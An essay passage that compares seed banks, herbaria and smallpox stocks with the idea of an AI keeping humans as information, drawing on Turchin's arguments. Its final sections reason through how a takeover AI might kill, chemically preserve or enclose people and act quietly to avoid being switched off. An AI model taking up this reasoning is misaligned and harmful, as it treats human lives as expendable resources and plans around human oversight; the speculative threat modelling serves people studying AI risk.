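Conservationists already have to choose between living populations and stored remains. Seed banks keep dried seeds in freezers, botanic gardens keep small living populations, and herbaria keep pressed, dead plants. In *Ex situ collections and their potential for the restoration of extinct plants*, Abeli, Dalrymple and colleagues (2019) found 13 attempts to use such collections to restore plants that had disappeared from the wild. Three succeeded, five partly succeeded, four failed and one was too recent to judge.

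Botanic gardens often start with a few plants, which then inbreed and lose genetic variation. Generations of watering and weeding can also favour plants that cope badly with stress in the wild. The effect is strongest in short-lived species and weak or absent in trees.

A small human colony would face similar problems, though slowly. A population with *N* breeding members keeps about (1 − 1/(2*N*))^*t* of its genetic variation after *t* generations. Over 20 generations, roughly 500 years, 100 people would keep about 90% and 10,000 people would keep 99.9%. The colony's culture would probably adapt to captivity much sooner. The grandchildren of the first residents might never have seen a stranger or looked for a job, so they would be poor evidence of how people behaved before captivity.

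Seeds in a bank don't adapt to captivity, but they also don't evolve as conditions outside change, and they slowly die even in the best storage. Some seeds can't go into an ordinary bank because drying kills them. Kew's *New techniques needed to conserve seeds of many threatened species* (2018) reports that 36% of critically endangered plant species have such seeds, and Botany One's *Not all seeds survive the vault* reports that about one in five of Chile's tree species may have them too. Conservationists can sometimes store these seeds in liquid nitrogen, but this takes specialised equipment and trained staff. Collectors therefore can't assume that a method that works for most species will work for the ones they most need to save.

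Herbarium specimens do worst. Abeli and colleagues describe an attempt to revive 26 kinds of plant that had died out in Belgium, using seeds 23 to 158 years old. Of 2,672 seeds, eight germinated, all from one species, and none grew into a viable seedling. Under the right conditions, however, plant material can survive far longer. Scientists have grown a date palm from a seed about 2,000 years old and a small flowering plant from tissue that had spent 30,000 years in Siberian permafrost.

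Frozen animal tissue also can't fully restore a lost species. The International Union for Conservation of Nature calls an animal produced by de-extinction a "proxy" because it differs materially from the species it replaces. A mammoth-like elephant would have no mammoth mother to learn from, just as a human grown from frozen cells would have no human culture unless someone supplied one.

These failures are only limited evidence against records, because conservationists usually value the species itself and want it growing in the wild again. A dead seed is a failure for them, but it may still contain readable DNA, and its label may record where the plant grew and when it flowered. An AI that wanted only information would need records it could read, and it could make any number of exact copies of a digital file. The conservation evidence applies more directly when the information exists only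 in a working organism, as with a new drug's effect on the whole body.

Smallpox is a closer comparison, since people value the virus for almost nothing except research. After the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, laboratories gave up their samples until only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially held live virus. Scientists have since sequenced many strains, and some argue that the sequences make the live virus unnecessary. But governments have repeatedly postponed destroying the small remaining stocks so that researchers can keep testing drugs and vaccines, though nobody proposes letting smallpox circulate again to see how it would evolve.

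### Preserving brains before scanning them

The cheapest policy could change as the AI developed. Scanning would be very expensive for an AI that had begun to improve itself but did not yet have much industry. At $4 billion a brain, one scan would cost as much as supporting 1,000 people for eighty years at $50,000 a year each. Most people would cost the AI less than that at first, because they already grow their own food. An AI that thought it might want information about humans later could therefore leave them alone until it could scan them cheaply. By then it might have so many other resources that it hardly needed theirs.

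This argument works only if the AI can scan people before it has a use for their planet. Turchin acknowledges that an AI in a hurry to build a Dyson sphere would probably take Earth apart, since Earth has about as much mass as the other rocky planets combined. He also thinks an AI is most dangerous when it is young, because people can still threaten it and their bodies are a convenient source of material.

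An AI in a hurry could preserve people's brains chemically and scan them centuries later. Preservation needs a pump, fixative and cold storage, all of which exist, rather than thousands of advanced microscopes. The brains of everyone alive would fit into a cube about 210 metres on a side. Turchin asks any AI that must kill people to do it as late as possible and in a way it could reverse, by freezing their brains or at least scanning them. He wants to give the dead a chance of revival, but preserving or scanning brains could also let an AI kill people early and still keep most of the information.

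To preserve everyone within a year, the AI would still have to treat 22 million people a day, while they were alive or soon after they died. People would fight back, and Turchin warns that any attempt at mass killing would make somebody more likely to switch the AI off. Only an AI that had already taken control could preserve brains on that scale. A weaker one might quietly preserve a few thousand brains from people who were dying anyway, which would be enough to estimate many population averages if it could correct for their age and illnesses.

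The AI also could not find out whether a preserved brain had kept its memories until it could scan and emulate one, whereas a seed bank can thaw a few seeds from each batch and see whether they germinate. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 were divided over whether even a well-preserved brain would keep enough of its memories. An AI that was equally unsure would do better to preserve most people and keep several thousand alive in an enclosure, in case the method had failed and it needed to try another. Once the first preserved brains had produced emulations that passed its tests, it could preserve the people in the enclosure too.
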